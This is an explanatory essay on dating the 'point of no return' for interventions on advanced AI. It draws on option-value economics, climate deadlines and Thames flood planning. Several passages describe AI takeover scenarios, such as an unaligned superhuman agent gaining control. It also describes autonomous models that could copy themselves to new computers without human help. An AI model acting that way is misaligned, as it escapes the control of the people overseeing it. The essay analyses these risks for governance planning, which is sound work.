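# Identifying points of no return for interventions on advanced AI

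## What a point of no return is for an intervention

The point of no return for an intervention is the time after which the intervention can no longer work. To make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous, governments, companies and researchers have proposed interventions such as limits on the size of the models a company may train, controls on the sale of specialised AI chips, security rules for finished models, and treaties among the countries that build them. Each can work only while certain conditions hold. For example, officials can control the sale of chips while a few factories make nearly all of them, and they can keep a dangerous model from criminals until somebody publishes it. Laws, inspections and treaties take months or years to put in place, so work on them has to begin well before the point of no return.

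### The date influence runs out

An early statement of the idea for AI, Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), came out of a question about careers. People who expect powerful AI soon tend to avoid plans that take a long time to produce results, because an AI takeover, meaning one or more AI systems in firm political control of the world, might come first. Kokotajlo thought they should plan around the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it by much, rather than the day of the takeover. They may lose that ability years before the takeover, and years before the milestones that forecasters usually discuss, such as a doubling of world output within four years.

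Kokotajlo gave three examples of a point of no return. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align its goals with what people want. Other developers will soon have their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. The AI might take years to gain control, but the outcome is settled. The second example involves no superhuman system. Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, their abilities are improving much faster than safety methods, and they earn so much money that any attempt to slow down meets too much political opposition. A movement for restraint might have succeeded earlier, when the opposition was smaller. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo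 added that the community of people worried about AI might fall apart or get worse at finding the truth.

In each of these cases, people lose the time to persuade rivals, the political room to act, or the ability to reason together, without an AI stopping anyone by force. Kokotajlo credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about existential risk in general, that we should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the catastrophe. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might decline over several years instead of disappearing in a day, and that the decline might already have begun.

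In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, Zack M. Davis took up that last concession. Davis accepted the practical advice but objected to the concept. Suppose a one-kilogram ball is falling towards the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on the means of stopping it. If a net can hold a momentum of up to X kilogram-metres per second, it becomes too late X/9.8 seconds after the drop, because the ball gains 9.8 metres per second every second. (Davis calls the limit a force, but the calculation uses momentum.) A net with a limit of 19.6 is too weak after two seconds, and one with a limit of 49 after five. Since the point of no return depends on the net, it would be odd to treat that point as given and use it to work out how strong a net to buy.

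A takeover would be a physical event that a historian could date. Davis argued that a point of no return is part of someone's plan, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a feature of the world. Davis also doubted that real influence is simple enough for anyone to identify such a date. Humanity lost some of its chances when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

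Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with nearly all of this and had not made the mistake. His post had tied the date to a "we", a group with some present influence that could shrink drastically. He measured loss against the influence the group has now, so chances missed in the past do not count, and the point of no return arrives when most of that influence is gone. Davis objected that the post mentioned gradual loss only as an afterthought, when gradual loss is what really happens and any single date is at best an approximation to it. A third commenter argued that if "could" covers everything physically possible, there is almost never a point of no return, because somebody could always type in the source code of a safe superintelligence.

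Kokotajlo later moved away from the term "point of no return" (PONR). In September 2022 he published another post, titled *Replacement for PONR concept*.

### A definition in five parts

Davis's objection counts against a single date for AI as a whole, but much less against a date for a particular intervention, because there the net is known. A point of no return for an intervention is the time after which a named actor can no longer make that intervention work at an acceptable cost. The definition therefore needs a standard of success, a ceiling on cost, and a closing condition, which is the fact about the world that, once true, makes the intervention infeasible.

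One example is an agreement between the United States and China to ban training runs above a certain size. The actor is the two governments. The standard of success might be that nobody completes a forbidden run for ten years, and the cost ceiling might be that existing AI services have to keep running. The closing condition would then be that there are enough chips outside monitored data centres for a forbidden run. Changing any of these parts changes when the point of no return comes. If the actor is the United States alone, the point may already have passed, since US law cannot bind Chinese developers. If success means a delay of two years, the point comes later. If both governments would switch off their AI data centres in an emergency, they no longer have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work inside them, so the ban survives even if monitoring there fails.

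A standard of success also sets a point of no return when the chance of success declines gradually. Suppose the chance that such a ban would hold falls steadily from 80% to 20% over six years, with no single decisive event. A government that counts anything below 50% as failure reaches its point of no return after three years, while one that would accept 30% reaches it after five. The rate of decline is an estimate, but the cut-off is the planner's choice. Two people who agree on the rate can still name different dates because they chose different cut-offs, and they should say so before they argue about which date is right.

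People say it is "too late" to intervene in situations that vary widely in how permanent they are. Sometimes the intervention has become practically impossible. No government, for example, can recall a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. More often the intervention is still possible but would require measures nobody would accept, such as having police search every building in a country for computer chips. What a government will accept depends on how frightened it is, so a disaster or a near miss can reopen an option that looked closed.

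Lack of political will is not in itself a closing condition, because a legislature that refuses to act this year may act after an accident or an election. But the delay can outlast the chance to intervene. If chips spread beyond tracking in 2030 and the will to track them returns in 2031, it returns too late. Political loss becomes a point of no return only when it amounts to lock-in, where a state of affairs has become too hard to leave or no one able to change it wants to.

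### The last start date

An actor who waits for the point of no return has waited too long, because every intervention has a lead time, the time from the decision to act until the intervention takes effect. For a treaty this covers negotiation, ratification and the setting up of inspections. Let T be the date on which the closing condition comes true, which nobody knows exactly, and let L be the lead time. Work that starts at time t is ready at t + L, and it is in time if T falls later than that. For an actor who wants a probability c of being in time, the last start date is the latest t for which

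$$P(T > t + L) \ge c$$

To use the formula, find the date by which the chance of closing reaches 1 − c, and subtract the lead time. Say an analyst sees a 10% chance that an intervention will have closed by the start of 2028 and a 50% chance that it will have closed by the start of 2031, and the lead time is 18 months. An actor who wants 90% confidence has to be ready by the start of 2028 and so must begin by mid-2026. An actor content with even odds can begin as late as mid-2029. With other lead times and the same forecast, the dates are these:

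| Lead time | Last start date for 90% confidence | Last start date for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | mid-2027 | mid-2030 |
| 18 months | mid-2026 | mid-2029 |
| 36 months | start of 2025 | start of 2028 |

Each extra year of lead time moves the deadline for starting one year earlier. In this example, the choice of confidence level moves it by three years, twice the lead time in the middle row, so two governments with identical forecasts could disagree by three years about when to begin. The appropriate confidence level depends on how harmful it is to act too early compared with too late, and on option value, the value of being able to choose later when more is known.

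An actor can miss its last start date without passing a point of no return. In the 18-month case, an actor who began in December 2026 would be ready in June 2028. If the chance of closing rises evenly between the analyst's two dates, it would be about 16% by then. The actor would have about 84% confidence of being ready in time instead of the 90% it wanted, and that may still be well worth having.

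Lead times are also uncertain, and the same event can affect both the lead time and the closing date. A crisis between two governments, for example, could prolong their negotiations and push each of them to develop AI faster. Someone who wants high confidence that an intervention will be ready in time, but treats the two as independent, will tend to set the last start date too late.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

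The formula has to be applied to specific closing conditions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) gives the fullest list of these for AI and examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they decided to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful systems.

A few facts about how AI models work explain most of the list. A current AI model consists of a very long series of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run huge quantities of data through the model and adjust the weights little by little. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both training and inference take place mostly on AI chips, which are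 processors that perform many calculations at once. The most common are graphics processing units, or GPUs. By the figures Barnett uses, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while the finished model runs on a cluster of a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training is therefore easier to find than copying or running a model, because it takes far more hardware.

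For this reason, Barnett builds his analysis around a ban on training. States would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would weaken the threshold, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett counts the option as preserved if major governments would still be able to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk. His test mostly sets aside whether they want to act today.

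The list has fifteen pathways in four groups. Barnett rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Force of the training threshold | | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
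| Dangerous models | | | Development; release; release of autonomous models |
| Politics | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Distributed training means splitting one training run across many small sites, each of which might be too small for the rules to cover. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Analysts' estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Inference scaling means running a finished model for longer on a problem to improve its performance. An autonomous model, in Barnett's sense, could obtain computers and copy itself to them without human help. A model counts as catastrophically dangerous if it could do harm on a vast scale, if it could substantially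 help to build a model that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either.

The ratings depend on what kind of thing has changed. All five entries in the last column concern knowledge or copies. Researchers cannot unlearn a better training method, and nobody can yet prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. Governments could in principle collect chips again because they are physical objects, but Barnett thinks that very wide dispersal might be irreversible in practice, whereas chips that a state has placed in hidden facilities could come back under control with enough political commitment. Three of the four reversible entries are political, which fits the distinction between lost capacity and lost will.

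Barnett also marks where one pathway may directly cause another and where one worsens another's effects. If states lose track of existing chips, distributed training becomes more dangerous because there is more unmonitored hardware to spread a run across. If states stop trusting the monitoring of chips, they may refuse international verification. If research restrictions fail, algorithms can improve further, and those improvements can make a small cluster sufficient for a dangerous model.

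Eight of the other fourteen pathways may directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett rates two of those eight, subverting monitoring and refusing verification, as reversible. But a government that refuses to admit inspectors and later lets them in cannot undo the existence of a model that someone trained in the meantime. A pathway's reversibility rating is therefore a poor guide to its urgency by itself, and a planner has to consider what the pathway could cause before anyone reverses it.

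When an intervention has several closing conditions, the first to come true ends it, so the last start date depends on their combined risk. Suppose five independent pathways each have a 10% chance of ending an intervention by the start of 2028. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To hold the combined risk to 10%, each would have to stay near 2%. Barnett stresses that his pathways are not independent, and where the same events drive several of them, the combined figure falls between 10% and 41%. Many of them would also make restraint more expensive without ruling it out. If monitoring failed, for instance, states could still power down their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but they would lose the economic benefits of inference. An analyst who dates a single pathway and ignores the others will still usually set the last start date too late.

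Barnett's ratings are judgements. He attaches no dates or probabilities to them and doubts that anyone could. Nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself. He warns that governments might discover where a threshold lay only after crossing it, and concludes that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return".

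He infers from this that governments should act early. He proposes tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few hands, developing monitoring methods, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and beginning talks between the United States and China. He describes the downsides as relatively small and says the measures do not amount to a halt. The inference is persuasive for these preparations, which have little downside if the alarm proves false, but it is weaker for an actual ban on training, which would have a large downside if started early by mistake.

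The claim about indicators conflates not knowing the trend in a quantity with not knowing the threshold at which an intervention stops being possible. Analysts can already measure some of the relevant quantities, and Barnett himself cites the share of the world's AI computing power in large data centres and the growth in the number of chips in smaller countries. They don't know the thresholds. An analyst who knows only the trend can still estimate a wide range of possible closing dates and use it in the formula, even if the resulting answer is uncomfortably early. The formula can't be used if the trend is unknown too. Barnett's claim has to be tested separately for each intervention, partly against historical cases. A case would count against him if people measured the decisive quantity beforehand, knew roughly what level was too high, and knew it early enough to cover the lead time.

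## Irreversibility and the value of keeping an option open

Economists first worked out the value of keeping options open in disputes over land. A government that leaves a forest alone this year can still build a road through it next year, but if it builds the road, it cannot get the forest back. If the government will know more next year about what the forest is worth, waiting has an advantage that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974) established this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considered the development of wild land. Henry (1974) also established it in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, which considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they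 don't mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to interventions on AI, because a government that lets a closing condition come true also makes an irreversible choice. Governments can use this reasoning to calculate how much they should pay to keep an intervention possible.

### The two-period model

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. A planner decides whether to develop a piece of land now or later. Let d be 1 if the land is developed and 0 if it is still wild. The first period yields a benefit B₁(d). The second yields B₂(d, θ), where θ stands for everything the planner doesn't yet know, such as how much people will value wild land. The planner learns θ at the start of the second period. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops now expects

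$$V(1) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

where E means the average over the possible values of θ. A planner who waits can look at θ first and then pick the better use of the land:

$$V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

Cost-benefit analysts have often left the learning out. They work out the average benefit of each use and assume that the planner will pick the use with the higher average:

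$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two valuations of waiting:

$$V(0) - V^*(0) = E[\max\{\cdot\}] - \max\{E[\cdot]\} \ge 0$$

Quasi-option value can't be negative, because a planner who learns θ can ignore it. Arrow and Fisher chose the name to distinguish the quantity from an older "option value" that depended on risk aversion. Many later writers, including Fisher, just call it option value.

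Suppose a road would bring 1 in the first period and 6 in the second. The forest brings nothing in the first period, and in the second it will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal odds. Building now yields 7. If the planner waits but learns nothing, the best choice in the second period is still the road, which yields 6, because the forest is worth only 5 on average. If the planner waits and learns what the forest is worth, they will keep it if it is worth 10 and build the road if it is worth 0, which yields 8 on average. The quasi-option value is 8 − 6 = 2, which is enough to make waiting better than building now.

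### Investment as an option

Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory, but doesn't have to, holds something like a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should include the option's value in the cost of building.

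Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth 1,100 today, so building now earns a net 100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price goes up, and then it will earn a net 650. Waiting is therefore worth about 295 today, which is half of 650, discounted by a year. The option to postpone adds about 195 to the 100 from building now, so the firm should wait even though the factory looks profitable today.

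Fisher showed that this option value has the same mathematical form as Arrow and Fisher's. Postponing has value only because the firm learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD likewise says that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

### Paying for an option and exercising it

In the forest and the factory, the option stays open if the planner does nothing. An intervention on AI is different because it may close by itself, and a government may have to pay to keep it open. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government will later learn that it has to restrain AI development, and that restraint would then be worth 20. Without preparation, there is a 50% chance that the option will have closed by then. With preparation, which costs 1, that chance falls to 10%. Preparing is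 then worth

$$0.2 \times 20 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 1.6$$

which is more than it costs. The break-even chance of needing restraint is 1/(20 × 0.4), or 12.5%, so preparation pays even if the government thinks it will probably never use it. The result depends just as much on how well the preparation works. If it reduced the chance of closing only to 30%, it would be worth 0.8 and would not pay.

The government could also restrain AI immediately. If restraint turns out to have been unnecessary, suppose that the lost benefits come to 10 before the government lifts it. The expected results of the three policies are:

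| Chance that restraint will prove necessary | Do nothing now | Prepare now | Restrain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.1 | −8.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.6 | −4.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 13.4 | 14.0 |

Preparing is the best policy anywhere between 12.5% and 75%. Only above 75% should the government restrain AI without waiting to learn more.

Preparation is like paying the premium on a financial option, and restraint is like exercising it. The premium is usually small compared with what the option controls. Registering AI chips, testing an inspection method and drafting a treaty are forms of preparation, whereas banning training is restraint. Barnett's advice to preserve options consists mostly of preparation, which is why it is easier to justify than a ban. Some measures are both preparation and restraint. For example, limiting chip exports keeps chips where officials can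 find them, but it also reduces manufacturers' sales from the first day.

### Restrictions can be irreversible too

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) pointed out that regulation, like pollution, can be irreversible because it sinks costs. Environmental economists had at first treated pollution as the irreversible choice and regulation as the cautious one. But a power company that has installed filters to meet a new rule can't recover the money if the pollution proves harmless. Such sunk costs are a reason to wait before regulating, while permanent damage is a reason to regulate early. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it can favor regulating too early or too late.

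Charles Kolstad examined the two effects together for greenhouse gases. In a 1992 model that Pindyck summarises, pollution is permanent, and a government learns about the damage it causes between the first and second periods. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning means that the government should emit less in the first period, as Arrow and Fisher would predict. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can justify either lower or higher emissions in the first period. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) describes a choice between emitting too little today and investing too little in equipment that may turn out to be wasted.

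Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. A government can pay a one-off cost to end emissions of a pollutant whose harm per unit drifts up and down at random. Under an ordinary analysis, the government should pay once the harm reaches a certain level. Pindyck found that it should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ depends on the discount rate and on the trend and volatility of the harm. With no trend, a discount rate of 4% and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the multiple is also 2. With a volatility of 40%, the multiple is about 3.7.

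These multiples don't apply to an intervention with a point of no return. In Pindyck's model, the government can end emissions at any time, and the only harm from waiting is the pollution that builds up in the meantime. If a government waited until the evidence of danger from AI had doubled, the chips might already have spread.

The general point does apply to AI, mainly to exercising an option. A halt to training might bankrupt companies and scatter research teams that would be hard to reassemble. Restrictions can also be politically hard to lift. The economist Charles Sims groups such inflexibility with sunk costs and notes that their combined effect is often larger than that of irreversible environmental damage. If the government in the example above could not lift an unnecessary restraint, and so lost 30 instead of 10, it would have to be about 91% sure that restraint was necessary before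 restraining AI immediately.

One remedy is to make the restriction temporary. In another 1996 paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, Kolstad found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A limit on AI training that lapses unless a legislature renews it would have the same advantage, though it might lapse while still needed.

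### When better information does not favour flexibility

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that a planner who expects to learn more should keep more flexibility in some decisions but not in others. He counted one source of information as better than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it as with the other.

If the choice is all or nothing, better information always favours keeping the option open. Similarly, a planner who decides how much farmland to turn into highway, and can never turn it back, should pave less now the more they expect to learn. But better information makes no difference to how much to pave today if it couldn't change what the planner does later, for example because the planner would leave the remaining farmland alone regardless.

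In Epstein's counterexample, a person spreads wealth over three periods. Money spent today is gone, so saving is the flexible choice. Before investing in the second period, the person learns something about the return. Better information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also improves the person's prospects, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer. At a value of 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar, and the two effects cancel out. Better information leads the person to save more if the value is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

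Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) reached a similar result for products that may prove harmful. For a utility function u, absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how strongly uncertainty makes people save. They showed that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. With the utility function in Epstein's savings example, this condition again requires relative risk aversion below 1. They call such conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

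Later work has narrowed the exception. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) found that better information favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but not where people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. An earlier version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, gives a useful test: the preference for flexibility holds if information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility.

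In AI, whether the prospect of learning more favors caution depends largely on whether the decision is a matter of degree. Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, so the chance to learn more about the model first is a clear reason to hold back. How many chips to sell abroad is a matter of degree, and a government that expects good early warning of danger might reasonably sell more because it trusts itself to react in time.

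### Learning before the option closes

Option value also disappears if nothing useful will be learned before the option closes. In the worked example, the government was certain to find out in time whether restraint was necessary. If there is only a chance s that it will, preparation is worth 1.6 × s and is worthwhile only if s is above 62.5%. If s is zero, the government gains nothing by preparing and must decide using what it knows today. In the example, it should then restrain AI immediately if it thinks the chance that restraint is necessary is above one in three, and otherwise not at all.

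A government may not learn much. Pindyck saw little evidence that uncertainty about the social cost of global warming, acid rain or species extinction was going away. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But people may learn about a new technology's effects only by using it. If so, halting AI development could delay the evidence that would show whether the halt was justified. Preparation has the advantage of letting development, and the learning that comes with it, continue.

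Continued development also creates a difficulty, which Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harm was obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

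Collingridge thought that better prediction could not solve the dilemma. He advised people to make decisions they can easily correct, meaning they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much harm. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also recommended, among other things, having more than one technology available, stopping any one of them from becoming too entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. A system of many small units, for instance, leaves more choices open than a system of a few large, specialised ones. An AI developer that runs a model only on its own computers can alter or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, but a developer that has published the weights can't.

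Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. The philosopher Marvin Croy objected, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), that people who can't predict a technology's harms also can't judge how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be too small or too rare to justify the expense. Croy concluded that following Collingridge's advice requires some ability to predict, which people often have. For example, anyone planning electric cars in 1990 could foresee their effects much better than carmakers in 1908 could foresee the effects of their own cars.

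Croy is right that the choice needs a forecast, but a rough one may be enough. In the worked example, the government only has to know whether the chance of needing restraint is above or below 12.5%. Even a government that can't tell 5% from 50% can compare the two mistakes. Preparing leaves it 0.6 worse off than doing nothing if the true figure is 5%, while doing nothing leaves it 3 worse off than preparing if the true figure is 50%.

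## How climate and flood planners calculate a last date for action

A rough forecast can show whether it is worth keeping an option open, but a planner also has to know when to start. Researchers in two fields have developed ways to calculate this date. Climate scientists calculate the year in which it becomes too late to begin cutting emissions. Flood planners estimate how long a sea wall or barrier will keep protecting the people behind it, and so when they must begin work on the next measure.

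### The climate point of no return

In *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) give a precise definition for climate policy. They first set a limit, such as 2 °C of warming. Nobody can predict the temperature exactly, so they count the climate as safe only if the chance of staying within the limit is above a chosen level, such as 90%. The point of no return is the first year in which even the most drastic emission cuts they consider feasible can no longer make the climate safe in 2100.

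A year later Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, applied the definition with a better model. They first chose a target, 1.5 °C or 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures in 2100, and the probability of meeting it. Next they chose a speed for the cuts. In their scenarios, emissions t years after 2015 are

$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{0.01t}\,(1 - a(t))\,(1 - m(t))$$

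where m is the share of energy from clean sources and a is the share of the remaining fossil emissions that power plants capture and store. Energy use grows by 1% a year. Until the cuts start, m stays at its 2015 level of 14% and a at zero. Afterwards both rise by 2 percentage points a year, which brings emissions to zero in about 43 years, or by 5 points a year, which takes about 17. As an extreme case, the researchers also let emissions stop overnight.

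Third, the researchers simulated many possible futures for each start year. They used a simple model of carbon dioxide and temperature that included random variation, and tuned it to reproduce the spread of results from a few dozen full climate models. Finally, they moved the start year later until too few of the simulated futures met the target. The table gives the resulting dates, with and without large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

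| Increase in clean share | Target | 90% chance | 67% chance | 67% chance, with carbon removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 1.5 °C | already too late in 2015 | 2018 | 2026 |
| 2 points a year | 2 °C | 2026 | 2035 | 2042 |
| 5 points a year | 1.5 °C | 2020 | 2027 | 2036 |
| 5 points a year | 2 °C | 2036 | 2045 | 2052 |
| Emissions stop at once | 1.5 °C | 2026 | 2034 | 2042 |
| Emissions stop at once | 2 °C | 2042 | 2051 | 2058 |

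Most of the variation in the table comes from people's choices. Relaxing the target from 1.5 °C to 2 °C delays the last date by about 16 years, and faster cuts delay it by about 10. Accepting a one-in-three risk of failure instead of one in ten adds 7 to 9 years, and carbon removal adds 6 to 10. Uncertainty about the climate matters less. Small changes to most of the model's parameters move the dates by four years or less, although the factor representing other greenhouse gases could move them by up to eight.

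As of December 2026, several of these dates have passed. The clean share of energy rose by less than half a percentage point in the decade to 2015. It has grown faster since, but still by well under 2 points a year, so the slower cuts have not begun. Meeting the 1.5 °C target would now require starting the faster cuts almost immediately or taking even more drastic measures. For 2 °C, the deadline for starting the slower cuts depends on how much risk of missing the target governments will accept. It is 2035 for a one-in-three risk, 2026 for one in ten, and 2022 for one in twenty. Aengenheyster and colleagues thought their dates might be a little too optimistic, because they had accounted only roughly for gases other than carbon dioxide and had allowed temperatures to exceed the target temporarily before 2100.

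### Delays that bring the date forward

These dates are the latest that cuts can start. They allow for the decades that the cuts take, but not for the time between a political decision and the first cuts. One expert quoted in *Klimawandel*, the Science Media Center's German collection of reactions to the 2018 paper, pointed out that climate measures need planning and preparation, some of them a lot. A government that needs five years to pass laws and prepare projects would have to decide by 2030 to meet the 2035 date.

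Van Zalinge and colleagues showed how much a delay can matter. They distinguished the time it takes for emissions to start falling from the further time before the amount of carbon dioxide in the air starts to fall. The points of no return for 2 °C fell around 2050 when they assumed that people could control the amount in the air directly, but between 2022 and 2029 under the more realistic assumption that people can control only emissions. They warned against taking the exact years seriously because their climate model was very simplified, but the gap of almost 30 years is much larger than the differences between their emission scenarios.

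### How much a defence can bear

Dutch water planners used to start from climate scenarios and work out the consequences, so when the national weather institute published new scenarios in 2006, they had to update their plans. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) started instead from the existing ways of managing flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. For each one, they asked how much the climate and sea level could change before it stopped meeting its objectives. They called that amount of change an adaptation tipping point, and then used scenarios to estimate when it would arrive. They found that the fresh water supply in the west of the country was likely to reach its tipping point before the flood defences did.

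Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) built a planning method on this idea in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. A measure's sell-by date is the date on which it reaches its tipping point. This date differs between scenarios, so planners run many of them and look at the range of dates. A rough estimate is enough, for instance that a measure will last about 50 years, and at least 40 and at most 60.

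When one measure reaches its tipping point, another has to take over, so the planners draw the possible sequences like a metro map. Each line is a measure, and the stations show where it ends and where planners can switch to another. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Measures A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Measure B would last only about five years, so anyone who chose it for its low cost would soon have to pay for another measure too. Measure C would last in all but one scenario.

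### Replacing the Thames Barrier

The Thames Barrier is a row of gates across the river in east London that close to keep the North Sea from flooding the city. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the long-term plan for these defences, describes two limits on what the barrier can take. It has to hold back a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. It also shouldn't close more than about 50 times a year on average, because frequent closures block shipping and leave too little time for maintenance. As the sea rises, ordinary high tides will come over the walls upstream unless the barrier closes against them too. Raising those walls would let more of these tides through safely, with fewer closures.

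Officials decided how high the defences must be at each stage, then used forecasts of sea-level rise to decide when they must reach each height. They review the evidence every five years and the whole plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main changes made to the deadlines after the first ten-year review.

| Measure | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline now |
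|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise walls upstream again | 2100 | 2090 |

The wall heights London needs stay the same when the deadlines change. For example, the first deadline for the upstream walls became 15 years earlier, with no change to the required heights, after the agency adopted a higher forecast of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of today's spring tides.

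Officials moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor ten years earlier because they now allow 30 years instead of 20 for planning, approval and construction. They still expect the barrier to stop giving enough protection in 2070, so monitoring sea level alone would not have revealed the change.

Officials are paying to keep seven possible designs available until they choose one. Four of the designs have very similar balances of costs and benefits. A new barrier would probably stand further downstream, where land is scarce, so the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* calls for securing the rights to land for every option until the decision. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole programme from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, including the cost of securing land.

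The plan also includes a point where London switches from one kind of measure to another. London can raise its upstream walls in 2050 and again in 2090, but a third increase would change the riverside too much. The Environment Agency expects that by 2120 it will need a barrier with locks for ships and a second set of gates, which could close against many ordinary high tides. Under current forecasts, such a barrier would cost too much to justify building in 2070. Much later, London may need a permanently closed dam.

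### Setting a trigger ahead of the threshold

To start replacing a defence in time, planners choose a signpost, which is something they can monitor, and a trigger, which is the value of the signpost at which they act. If a defence can bear a rise in sea level of x*, the sea is rising at a rate r and the replacement takes L years, the work has to start by the time the rise reaches

$$x_{\text{trigger}} = x^* - rL$$

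Suppose a barrier can withstand another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise and takes 30 years to replace. Planners need a trigger, the amount of rise at which work must start. Between 1990 and 2018 the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the Thames, rose by 3.6 millimetres a year. At that rate it would rise 11 centimetres during the work, so the trigger could be as high as 39 centimetres. The highest official forecast for Southend is a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, an average of about 10.5 millimetres a year. At that rate the sea would rise more than 31 centimetres in 30 years, so the trigger would have to be below 19. The trigger therefore depends partly on the forecast. If planners choose the lower trigger and the sea keeps rising slowly, they will start more than 50 years too early. They can avoid some of that waste by monitoring the rate of the rise as well as the level, and lowering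 the trigger if the rise speeds up.

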